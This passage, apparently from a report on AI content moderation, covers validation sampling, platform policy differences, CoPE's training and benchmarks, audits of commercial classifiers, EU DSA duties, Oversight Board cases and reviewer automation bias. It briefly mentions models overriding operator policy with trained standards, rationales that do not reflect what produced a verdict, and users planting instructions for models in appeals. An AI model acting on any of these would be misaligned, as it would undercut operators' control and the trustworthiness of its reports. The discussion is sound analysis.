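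The sample should come from all the posts that the software assigns to the class, including any that don't belong there, because the system may be right about every genuine resistance fighter and still misjudge the modern militants that the software has grouped with them. The sample should exclude posts that the team used to write the rule.

The acceptable error rate depends on the referral threshold. The earlier prices put that threshold at 5%, so the system can take over once the team is reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of its verdicts are wrong. For 95% confidence, the team needs a sample of 59 posts with no mistakes, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. The operator should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps adding posts until the result looks good will sometimes approve a system that isn't good enough. The rest of the reference set should also show no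 new errors.

After the change, the operator should continue random audits of the class, having decided beforehand what result would bring referrals back. The resistance posts arrive at 150 a day, so a sample of 153 takes just over a day to collect. Labeling it, with two people judging each post, takes a little less than one expert's working week. For a question that comes up four times a day, collecting a sample of the same size would take more than five weeks, and the operator may do better to keep referring it.

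## Why criteria differ across platforms

A moderation system that passes this kind of trial on one platform may fail it on another, even with the same model and the same posts. The second platform's policy team may ban different things or define the same word differently. It may also disagree about which mistakes are worse or what should happen to a post that breaks the rules.

### The statue post on three platforms

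Suppose the thread shows that the user admires the assassin for killing a tyrant three centuries ago. No facts are missing, but three operators could still treat the post differently:

| | History forum | Children's game | News site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No glorifying violence | No violent talk | No glorifying violence |
| What "violence" means | Killing or injury within living memory | Any killing or injury outside the game's own story | Any real killing or injury, past or present |
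| Worse mistake | Wrongful removal | Missed violation | Wrongful removal |
| Usual action | Delete the post | Block the message before anyone sees it | Hide the comment behind a warning |
| Result for the statue post | Stays up | Blocked | Hidden |

The history forum and the news site have the same rule, word for word, but only the news site's definition covers a killing from three centuries ago. An operator that copied the rule without the definition would leave out most of what determines which content the rule covers.

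When the system is unsure, its verdict also depends on how bad the platform considers each kind of mistake. If the game's operator considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the system should block any message with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rules. If the news site considers a wrongful deletion three times as bad as a missed violation, the system should delete a comment only when that chance is above 75%.

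The choice of action also affects the threshold. Hiding a comment does less harm than deleting it, because readers can still open it. If the news site considers a wrongly hidden comment only as bad as a missed violation, and hiding prevents most of the harm, it should hide comments with more than about a 50% chance of breaking the rules. It would then hide a comment with a 60% chance but not delete it.

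### Why labels do not transfer

Suppose the game and the history forum each judge the same 1,000 posts. The game's team would remove 200, and the forum's team would remove 50 of those 200 and no others. A classifier that reproduced the game's labels perfectly would agree with the forum's team on 850 posts, or 85%. But it would remove 150 posts that the forum allows, so its precision there would be only 25%. A classifier that reproduced the forum's labels perfectly would catch only 50 of the game's 200 violations, also 25%. Better training can't fix this, because both classifiers already match their labels exactly.

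Pooling the labels doesn't help either. The statue post would appear once as "remove" and once as "allow", and a classifier that receives only the post can at best give it a 50% chance of being a violation. The contradiction disappears if the classifier also receives the policy, because each label is correct under the policy it came from.

Operators can share more of the work if labellers record facts instead of verdicts. "Admires a killer" and "killing more than a century ago" are true of the statue post on every platform. Each operator can then apply its own rule to those facts, although the labellers may not have recorded every fact it needs.

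### Published rules on violence

Real policies differ in similar ways. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* forbid users to "promote, glorify, or incite violence against individuals or groups". The current guidelines took effect on 15 October 2025, according to Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media*. Mastodon's *Community Standards* forbid calls for people to be "assassinated, murdered, or physically attacked", and support for violent groups and for ideologies built on violence.

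The post "She killed a tyrant. What a hero" probably breaks Bluesky's rule, which covers glorifying violence and sets no time limit. The post doesn't call for any action, so it would break Mastodon's rule only if the assassin belonged to a violent group or moderators read the ban on promoting violence broadly. "We need more like her" is closer to a violation on Mastodon, because it can be read as a call for another assassination. Labeling a post only as "violates the violence policy" would hide this difference.

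Platforms can differ in the action they take when content meets their criteria. *YouTube updates gambling content rules* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that in October 2025 YouTube changed its criteria for age-restricting fictional violence. It replaced a description of people being tortured, dismembered or decapitated with a broader reference to violence against non-combatants. YouTube puts an age limit on scenes that meet these criteria, so a model trained to predict which scenes meet them would be a poor guide to what another platform should delete. The new wording also requires somebody to decide who counts as a combatant, much as the forum had to do for its resistance fighter.

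Moderation decisions can depend on how a platform defines a category, even when the category's name stays the same. *Content moderation*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists "It is a great time to invest in gold!" among comments that a platform might allow. In the guide's example, Claude allows the comment when given only a list of category names, including "Specialized Advice", but flags it when the prompt defines that category as including any financial advice.

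### Training one model on contradictory policies

Under policy-as-prompt, one model can serve many platforms. *ModerationPrompts*, a published collection of instructions, contains versions of the same task based on Bluesky's guidelines and on Meta's standards. A supplier could likewise serve the history forum and the children's game from a single copy of the model.

This works only if the model follows the text it receives. A model that has learned what people usually call hate speech can do well under an ordinary policy without reading it closely, then fail under an unusual one. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another:

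1. For each area, such as hate speech or drug sales, the researchers wrote a moderate policy with many inclusions and exceptions.
2. They wrote four more versions, ranging from very permissive to very strict, each in noticeably different words.
3. In some areas, they made three to five small variations on each of the five policies by removing a definition or subcategory. One hate-speech policy might protect a group that the next leaves out, with the rest of the text unchanged.
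4. They labelled the same posts under every version, which produced about 15 to 25 policies, each with its own set of labels, for each of these areas.
5. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, on combinations of policy, post and label. It answers 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't.

If a post meets the criteria of 9 out of 20 policies, a model that ignores the policy can judge it correctly under at most 11 of them. To do better, the model has to use the differences between the policies. Small differences matter most, because without them a model could learn to recognise a strict policy by its general tone and remove more posts under it.

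The researchers produced the labels with a paraphrasing method they call Binocular Labeling. For the four stricter or more permissive versions, they used the paraphrase as the final policy so that CoPE would have to recognise the same idea in different words. People then corrected the remaining discrepancies. Zentropi's *CoPE-A*, the documentation for the first model, reports a training set of about 60,000 labels.

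The method requires policies that people apply almost identically, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between them. The researchers also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its writer intended. A platform can still write such rules, but CoPE's training gives little reason to expect it to apply them well. CoPE answers with one digit, so it cannot return the forum's FACTS or POLICY. An operator could use the digit's probability to decide what to refer, but would have to work out whether the problem was a missing fact or an unclear rule.

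### CoPE's results

The 2025 paper says that the researchers tested CoPE in seven areas, but it gives figures for only five. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for a successor, covers all seven with a newer test. It was last updated in May 2026. The table gives F1 scores from both tests, with CoPE-A as the original model and CoPE-B as its text-only successor:

| Area | CoPE-A, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2025 | CoPE-A, 2026 | CoPE-B, 2026 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
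|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Violence | | | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Drugs | | | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

These are good results for small models. Across the seven areas of the 2026 test, CoPE-B averages 0.81 and GPT-5.4 averages 0.78. But CoPE-B's lead comes entirely from toxicity and violence. In the other five areas, GPT-5.4 averages 0.84 and CoPE-B averages 0.82.

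Toxicity is the most revealing area because Zentropi's policy for it is unusually narrow. In the 2025 paper, the category covered only incivility towards other people in the conversation. Judging by the recall figures, the 2026 test contained just 33 toxic posts. GPT-5.4 caught all of them but raised about 47 false alarms, while CoPE-B caught 28 and raised about 9. GPT-5.4 may have applied the ordinary, broader meaning of "toxic", which covers many posts that the policy allows. An operator would prefer GPT-5.4's verdicts to CoPE-B's only if a missed violation were at least 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

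Comparing CoPE-B with the Gemma model it was built from better shows what the training added. Average F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.81, with the largest gains in toxicity (0.65 to 0.80) and violence (0.63 to 0.75). F1 fell for sexual content (0.87 to 0.81) and drugs (0.81 to 0.76). Training on contradictory policies therefore seems to help most when a policy departs from common usage.

Ethos, a hate speech dataset, was the only test in the 2025 paper that used outside labels with a known policy and had reported results. CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84 on it, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two models trained on fixed categories, scored 0.83 and 0.82. CoPE's advantage was thus much smaller on outside data, although ordinary hate speech does little to test a model's flexibility.

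The results need independent checking because the developers have a commercial interest in them. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which offers CoPE as a hosted service and requires a commercial licence for the version that accepts images, as Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* states. The company wrote the test policies and produced most of the correct answers. It kept the test posts and policies out of the training data, which prevents memorisation, but its models may still do better with rules written the way its staff write them. Both CoPE models were developed and tested for American English, so their results offer little evidence of how they perform in other languages.

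Anyone can download the text-only models, so an outside group could run such a check, but this also makes the models useful for censorship. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a finding that at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. They recommend licences that prohibit mass surveillance, but CoPE-B's licence is more permissive, and Zentropi only discourages using the model for mass surveillance.

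### Standards built into the model

A model that doesn't fully follow a platform's policy usually falls back on standards from its training. Anthropic's guide warns that Claude may flag content it classifies as particularly dangerous "regardless of the prompt used". In the guide's example, Claude may flag sexually explicit posts on an adult website that allows them, even if the operator's prompt tells it not to.

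The warning appears in an edition of the guide that names Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among Anthropic's newest models. The warning includes no error rates, so an operator can't tell from it how often the problem occurs or whether a newer model has it. A standard learned in training, unlike a hidden instruction from the developer, has no text that anyone could read or remove.

An operator can measure the problem by testing steerability, which is how reliably a model changes its decisions correctly when given a different policy. Suppose a supplier collects 200 explicit posts that the children's game bans and the adult site allows. Under the game's policy, the model flags 198 of them. Under the adult site's policy, it should flag none but flags 60. It changed its decision correctly on 138 posts, or 69%. A test with only the game's policy would have shown 99% accuracy and missed the problem.

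If the model fails this test, the operator can try using it to identify facts instead of making the decision. For example, the model could classify whether a picture shows a sexual act, and ordinary software could apply the site's rule. This might keep the model's own standards for what should be online from affecting the decision, but it won't help if the model refuses to describe the picture. The operator would then need a different model.

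Fixed-category services are even less flexible. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that returns flags and scores for the company's own categories of harm. An operator can choose which categories to act on and set a threshold for each, but can't redefine the categories. Llama Guard 4's weak response to Bluesky's policy suggested that replacing the categories in a prompt may not work well either.

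### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited moderation services that many platforms can rent. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to systems from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The table gives error rates for two of their four test collections. One contains mostly explicit hate speech in long comments, and the other contains implicit hate speech, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs.

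| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

An operator can correct some of these errors by moving the threshold. On a third collection, partly written by AI, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75% of hateful ones. It still gave a randomly chosen hateful statement a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful statements, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones. Google's service ranked such pairs correctly only 67% of the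 time on the explicit comments, so moving its threshold would mostly have traded one kind of error for the other.

Other errors came from how the services recognised hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a score and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black". In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate speech.

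Such errors affect some platforms far more than others. Suppose a service wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts that mention a group and 2% of other harmless posts. It would wrongly flag about 2.4% of all harmless posts on a gardening forum where 2% of them mention a group, but 9.2% on a support forum for gay teenagers where 40% do. The supplier could still advertise the same average accuracy to both forums.

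The audit is a limited guide to the services operators can buy now. Those services may have changed since 2024, and the researchers had to match each supplier's categories to test collections that defined hate speech differently. A removal that the audit counted as a mistake might be correct under a stricter policy, but an operator would have trouble telling which it was if the supplier didn't disclose its definitions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that suppliers give better guidance on thresholds and explain their services' weaknesses.

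### Global rules and local norms

One platform may also need different criteria for different communities. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six workshops with 33 people who worked on moderation at technology companies, universities and nonprofits. Participants wanted moderation to be both consistent and sensitive to context, and described how these aims conflict on a global platform.

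One participant, who also moderated a community, described a vulgar word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. A platform that removes the word everywhere imposes an American norm, but allowing it leaves up posts that many readers consider misogynistic. A Twitter researcher said that people in Saudi Arabia and Finland disagree about what counts as an intimate image, but added that "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies". Others thought operators responded to such conflicts by enforcing only the rules that nearly everyone agrees on, such as bans on racial slurs.

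Some participants called platforms' rules too vague, while another complained of "super granular policy". Both could be right if the first complaint was about the public policies and the second about the internal guidelines. Both documents may also omit local exceptions.

Susan Benesch, who runs the nonprofit Dangerous Speech Project, suggested universal definitions that moderators apply differently in different cultures. A platform might define an insult once and keep local notes on which words are insulting. She also noted that some users have values that the operator would consider terrible. An operator can use local notes to determine what a word means in Australia, but if it lets local opinion decide who deserves protection, it may permit abuse of a minority.

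The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before operators could easily give a language model a local version of the rules. A local version may now take only one extra paragraph, but the operator still has to test it. If 20 local versions each needed a reference set of 1,000 posts, experts who label 350 posts a week would need 57 working weeks to label them all. Someone would also have to decide which version applies when an Australian replies to an American.

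Blackwell invited people with relevant expertise, approaching only industry participants she already knew. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated. The discussions are good evidence of the problems these professionals see, but they can't show how often global rules cause wrong decisions. They also didn't include outsourced reviewers, who may know more about local language than the people who write the rules.

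Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, extend the case for separate criteria to individual users. They interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing, including someone recovering from an eating disorder who wanted to see friends' photographs without the food. Their browser extension lets users describe what they want to avoid, then blurs or redraws only that part of a post. This suits distressing posts that no platform would ban. Because it changes only what one user sees, it can't replace a rule against threats or publishing somebody's address, which put the victim in danger even if the victim never sees the post.

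### What platforms can share

Shared standards would give users who move between platforms fewer rules to learn and make it easier for researchers to compare error rates. Several of Blackwell's participants complained that companies define harassment differently. Small operators would benefit most, since many have no policy team. Whether platforms should share standards depends largely on what they would share.

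The case for sharing labels across platforms is strongest for lists of known illegal images. When the law has settled that a picture is illegal, the history forum and the children's game must both remove it, so a label from one is valid for the other. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, who otherwise reject a common boundary for harmful content, accept that platforms must remove clearly illegal material. A shared list still needs a way to correct mistakes, because an error like the one over the Colombian police cartoon could affect every participating platform.

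Platforms that start from the same shared policy can also end up with different criteria. ROOST hosts "policy packs", which are rules that contributors publish for other platforms to use, including sets on teenage safety and violent extremism. A small operator can start with a tested policy and change the parts that don't suit it. The history forum might borrow the extremism policy but add an exception for historical propaganda, and it would then have to test the new version.

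A shared model spreads its errors more widely, even when each operator writes its own policy. Suppose three platforms have the same rule, and a user tries to publish the same lawful post on each. If their systems make independent mistakes on 5% of such posts, all three will wrongly remove it about once in 8,000 attempts. If all three use the same model and settings, they will do so once in 20. Real models are not fully independent, so using different suppliers would help less than this. But many posts can be affected. Perspective alone processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

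Platforms or communities can also pool their past decisions. Crossmod, an early system for Reddit, used decisions from many communities to help moderators find comments they would probably remove. Pooling works well for abuse that nearly every community rejects. It also gives a new community some guidance before it has made many decisions of its own.

Pooling works less well for the statue post. Suppose a pooled system predicts that 88 of 100 communities would allow the post and 12 would remove it. The children's game should follow the 12, because they may be the only ones with rules like its own. Following the majority would give the game the wrong answer, and adding another hundred history forums would make that answer look more certain. The game could give more weight to communities whose past decisions resemble its own, and refer a post to its policy team when those communities disagree.

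## Appeals and responsibility for delegated decisions

Suppose the history forum rents a model from a supplier, borrows a published policy pack and adds its own exception. The system then removes a post about the statue that the forum's rules allow. The supplier trained the model, an outside contributor wrote most of the policy, and the forum's staff let the verdict take effect. The user may reasonably ask who is responsible, and the answer depends on what "responsible" means:

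- Causing the decision. The model's verdict led the enforcement software to delete the post. An operator can delegate this.
- Explaining the decision. Somebody has to tell the user which rule the post broke and why. A model can write the explanation, but the operator has to check that such explanations are accurate.
- Reversing the decision. Software can restore posts in routine cases. The operator must keep the power to overrule it, because otherwise it has given up control altogether.
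- Answering for the decision. This means facing the user, a regulator or a court, and bearing the consequences. The operator can't delegate it. A contract may let the forum recover money from its supplier, but the user's complaint is still against the forum.

Different people can hold these responsibilities in the same case. In the Colombian police cartoon case, one reviewer's mistaken entry caused the removals. The reviewers who heard the appeals could reverse individual removals but not the entry itself, and Meta had to answer to the Oversight Board for all of it.

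### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its duties on the company that provides a service, whatever software the company uses. Four articles of the Act, as adopted, matter most for delegated moderation:

| Article | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation rules and tools in its terms, including algorithmic decisions and human review, and apply the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights |
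| 15 | Report at least once a year on its moderation, including the purpose, accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, and the number of complaints and reversals |
| 17 | Give users a clear and specific reason for each restriction, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to contest the decision |
| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on those complaints |

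Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt from Articles 15 and 20. The forum might therefore have to give users reasons for its decisions without having to run a complaints system.

The error rate in Article 15 is easy to confuse with the number of reversals. Suppose an operator removes 100,000 posts in a year, 9,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 2,000 removals and win 600 times. The operator could accurately report that 30% of appeals succeeded, or that it reversed 0.6% of removals, but its real error rate is 9%. Measuring that rate requires a random audit, because most users with a good case never appeal. The largest platforms also have to break down their accuracy by official EU language. This would help to test the complaints about Meta's performance outside English, but not those about Arabic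 or Hindi, which aren't official EU languages. Reports used to vary widely in format, but the European Commission has introduced common templates, and platforms published the first reports that use them in February 2026.

Article 17 would require the forum to tell the user that software removed the post and which rule it applied, but not how the model reached its decision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database so outsiders can study them in bulk. Micro and small companies are exempt from that duty too.

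Article 20 covers people whose reports an operator rejected, as well as those whose posts it removed. Operators must decide complaints "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Act therefore lets software make the first decision alone but requires people to be involved in the complaint. How much they must do is less clear. One operator might have an employee read every appeal, while another might have software propose answers and a supervisor approve them in batches. The second arrangement arguably satisfies the words of the article, but it offers the user much less human review.

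### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta didn't let people appealing on Facebook and Instagram explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's explanation and allow up to three attached files. The company had faced a possible fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover, or more than €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

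A text box can let users add context that their post lacks. The user who posted the statue could write that the thread was about the lack of statues of women and attach a screenshot. Without that, whoever heard the appeal would have had only the same picture and caption as before. The user's explanation is less useful when the rule itself is unclear, and an operator that passes it to a model has to guard against users who write instructions for the model instead. The published commitments cover what users can submit, but not how much of the decision Meta may leave to software.

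In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress that covered its complaints system, among other things. The first fine under the Act for a very large platform was €120 million for X, over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Although that decision didn't concern appeals, it extended responsibility up the chain of ownership to the people able to change how the service works. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission addressed the decision to X's EU company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally, because Musk controls them.

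### The Oversight Board's first account decision

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, its first case about permanently disabling an account. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had published two posts showing a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third that used a sexual insult against her. Meta reviewed these posts together only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After the employees' first escalation, Meta removed the insult but left the bullseye posts up. After the second, it identified those posts as threats and disabled the account.

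The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned that Meta had left clear threats online for so long. Somebody without contacts at the company would have had no way to get the threats removed. A good appeals process for banned users would not have helped the journalist, who needed Meta to reconsider posts it had left up.

The Board also found that Meta's published rules contradicted each other. On one page, the penalty for five strikes was a 30-day restriction on posting, while on another that penalty applied after ten. A model given both pages couldn't follow both. Reviewers deciding whether one violation was bad enough to end an account had only broad factors to consider, such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board wanted a more detailed framework, because loose criteria can lead to different decisions on the same facts, but it wanted reviewers to keep some discretion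 in case rigid criteria missed signs of danger.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who had lost accounts and thought no human had been involved, even in their appeals. Some said Meta rejected an appeal within moments. The Board called these accounts anecdotal, and people who feel wronged are more likely to write in, so the comments can't show how often this happens. Users couldn't bring such bans to the Board themselves, and this case reached it because Meta chose to refer it.

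Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations. It offered principles for the whole industry, several of which concern automation:

- Operators should tell users what part automation played in reviewing their behaviour and imposing a penalty.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal.
- An appeal isn't effective if the operator runs the same inputs through the same automated process again.
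- Operators should prioritise human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation can end an account.

The Board accepts that AI can make appeals more accurate, so these principles don't rule out using software in appeals. The severity of a penalty is easy to identify, even when a system has trouble recognising an edge case. If a wrongful ban does $1,000 of harm and a careful review costs $10, a reliable review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. With these figures, an operator would probably want a person to consider every appeal against a single-violation ban.

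In January, Meta promised on its case page, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to implement the Board's decision. The Board then upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations, so Meta had little to implement.

Account decisions can remain difficult even with human review, as the next case shows. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an Instagram account that had posted only a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The account's name contained a racial slur. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account. Meta referred the decision to the Board because it has difficulty judging a user's intentions from a profile alone. The Board has asked for comments on how much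 context and discretion should matter.

### Should AI only assist?

Neumann and colleagues would go further than the Act or the Board. Neumann and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. People should be able to contest moderation decisions.
2. This requires somebody to be accountable for each decision.
3. A language model can't be accountable.
4. Therefore, models should only assist people, who make the decisions.

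The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Somebody has to be accountable, but it needn't be whoever judged the post. When a contractor's employee removed a post from Facebook, the user didn't learn the reviewer's name and couldn't question them. The reviewer answered to their employer, while Facebook answered to the public. After Facebook removed the photograph of the girl fleeing a napalm attack, its chief operating officer admitted the mistake. A company that replaces the reviewer with a model is just as accountable as before.

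A platform may still lose something when no person considers a case. A reviewer can notice that a rule is producing an absurd result and tell a supervisor, even if nobody asked them to look for such cases. This safeguard is weak, since Facebook's reviewers had probably removed the napalm photograph thousands of times before the public protest. A reviewer can also be asked later what they noticed and how they understood the rule. Their memory may be unreliable, but a model asked the same question generates a new answer rather than recalling the decision.

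Users may also want a person to hear their side, even if the outcome is the same. Some of the people who wrote to the Board had lost friends, customers or years of contacts. A lower error rate doesn't satisfy this wish to be heard. The wish seems a much stronger reason to involve a person when somebody loses an account than when a forum deletes a joke.

Requiring a person to approve every verdict would probably do little for these users. A platform that makes a million decisions a day would need 2,000 reviewers, each handling 500 posts and spending about 58 seconds on each one in an eight-hour day. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified account, which, according to Fabbri, the Commission considered too short to verify somebody's identity. Judging a post often takes less time than verifying an identity, but a disputed post can take far longer. An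 operator can give reviewers more time for each case by assigning them only appeals, severe penalties and questions the policy doesn't answer.

The argument therefore supports human appeals better than it supports a ban on automated first decisions. It also gives the operator a reason to keep good records. An operator that can't find out which policy, model and evidence produced a removal is still responsible for it, but can tell the user very little about why it happened.

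### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A model's rationale may not describe what produced its verdict. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it. If the model reasons first, the reasoning can affect the verdict, but so can features of the post that the model never mentions, such as the name of an ethnic group. Quoting the policy is weak evidence that the rationale is accurate, since the models in Chance and Chang's tests repeated the policy's definitions whichever verdict they gave.

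An operator can test a model's rationale by changing the feature it cites. Suppose a model removes 200 posts about assassins and cites praise for a killing each time. Engineers delete the praise and try to leave everything else unchanged. If the model then allows 150 of the posts but still removes 50, praise wasn't necessary for those 50 removals. The model may be reacting to the word "assassin". The other 150 results support the rationale but don't prove it, because the engineers may have deleted something else that mattered along with the praise.

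The reason a model gives for removing a post can justify the removal without having caused it. If the post does praise a killing and the rule forbids that, the removal was correct, and the user can check both points. On appeal, staff should therefore treat the reason as a claim about the post and check it against the post and the policy. The operator also needs to know how the model will treat future posts, because a model that reacts to the word "assassin" will eventually remove a biography that contains it.

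### When reviewers defer to the AI

People find it harder to check a decision when they have already seen the AI's answer, because they tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured the effect of the interface. They asked 450 people in Germany to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each one broke. A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one law recommended by the AI, with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and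 deliberately wrong advice on another. The table shows how often they chose the right law:

| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Arguments for and against made people much better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was right, the small difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice did the most damage when it was close to the right answer. This is worrying for appeals because a model's mistakes on difficult posts are likely to be plausible. People also took longer when given the arguments, with a median of about 236 seconds instead of 204.

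If the percentages are taken at face value, a single recommendation leads to more correct answers overall than arguments on both sides only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Its accuracy on appeals may well be lower, since users are more likely to contest bad decisions. Suppose the system was wrong in 300 of 1,000 appeals and reviewers behaved like these participants. With a recommendation and rationale, they would get about 255 appeals wrong, including 162 where they failed to correct the system. With arguments on both sides, they would get about 204 wrong, including 78 such failures. The participants weren't trained moderators, so the real numbers could be quite different.

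Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent deference. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of marked work with an obviously wrong score of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

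When the score was too harsh, teachers gave marks 22% further from the fair score if they thought it came from an AI. The regression estimate of this difference is 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, though the raw averages differed by only 0.2. When the score was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference. If moderators behave similarly, they may be slower to correct a wrongful removal by software than one by a colleague. But even when the harsh score was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers were off by about 1.4 points on average, so most of the error was not due to the AI label.

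An operator that gives its appeal reviewers the model's rationale to save them time may make the model's mistakes more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a wrong AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning had less than half the odds of answering correctly that they had without help. At that rate, a rater who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 52% of the time. Showing the wrong judgement alone had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

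Hiding the model's verdict from the reviewer is harder in an appeal than in an ordinary audit, because the reviewer knows that the user objects to it. An operator can partly avoid this by mixing appealed posts into the normal review queue. The reviewer first judges the post and its context without knowing it was appealed, then reads the user's explanation, and sees the model's rationale only after recording a decision.

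The operator should also measure how often its reviewers correct the system's mistakes. It could take 100 removals that the policy team knows to be wrong, restore the posts, and then add the removals to the appeals queue. If reviewers uphold 40 of the removals, a user whose post was wrongly removed has only about a 60% chance of winning an appeal, even though a person considers every appeal.
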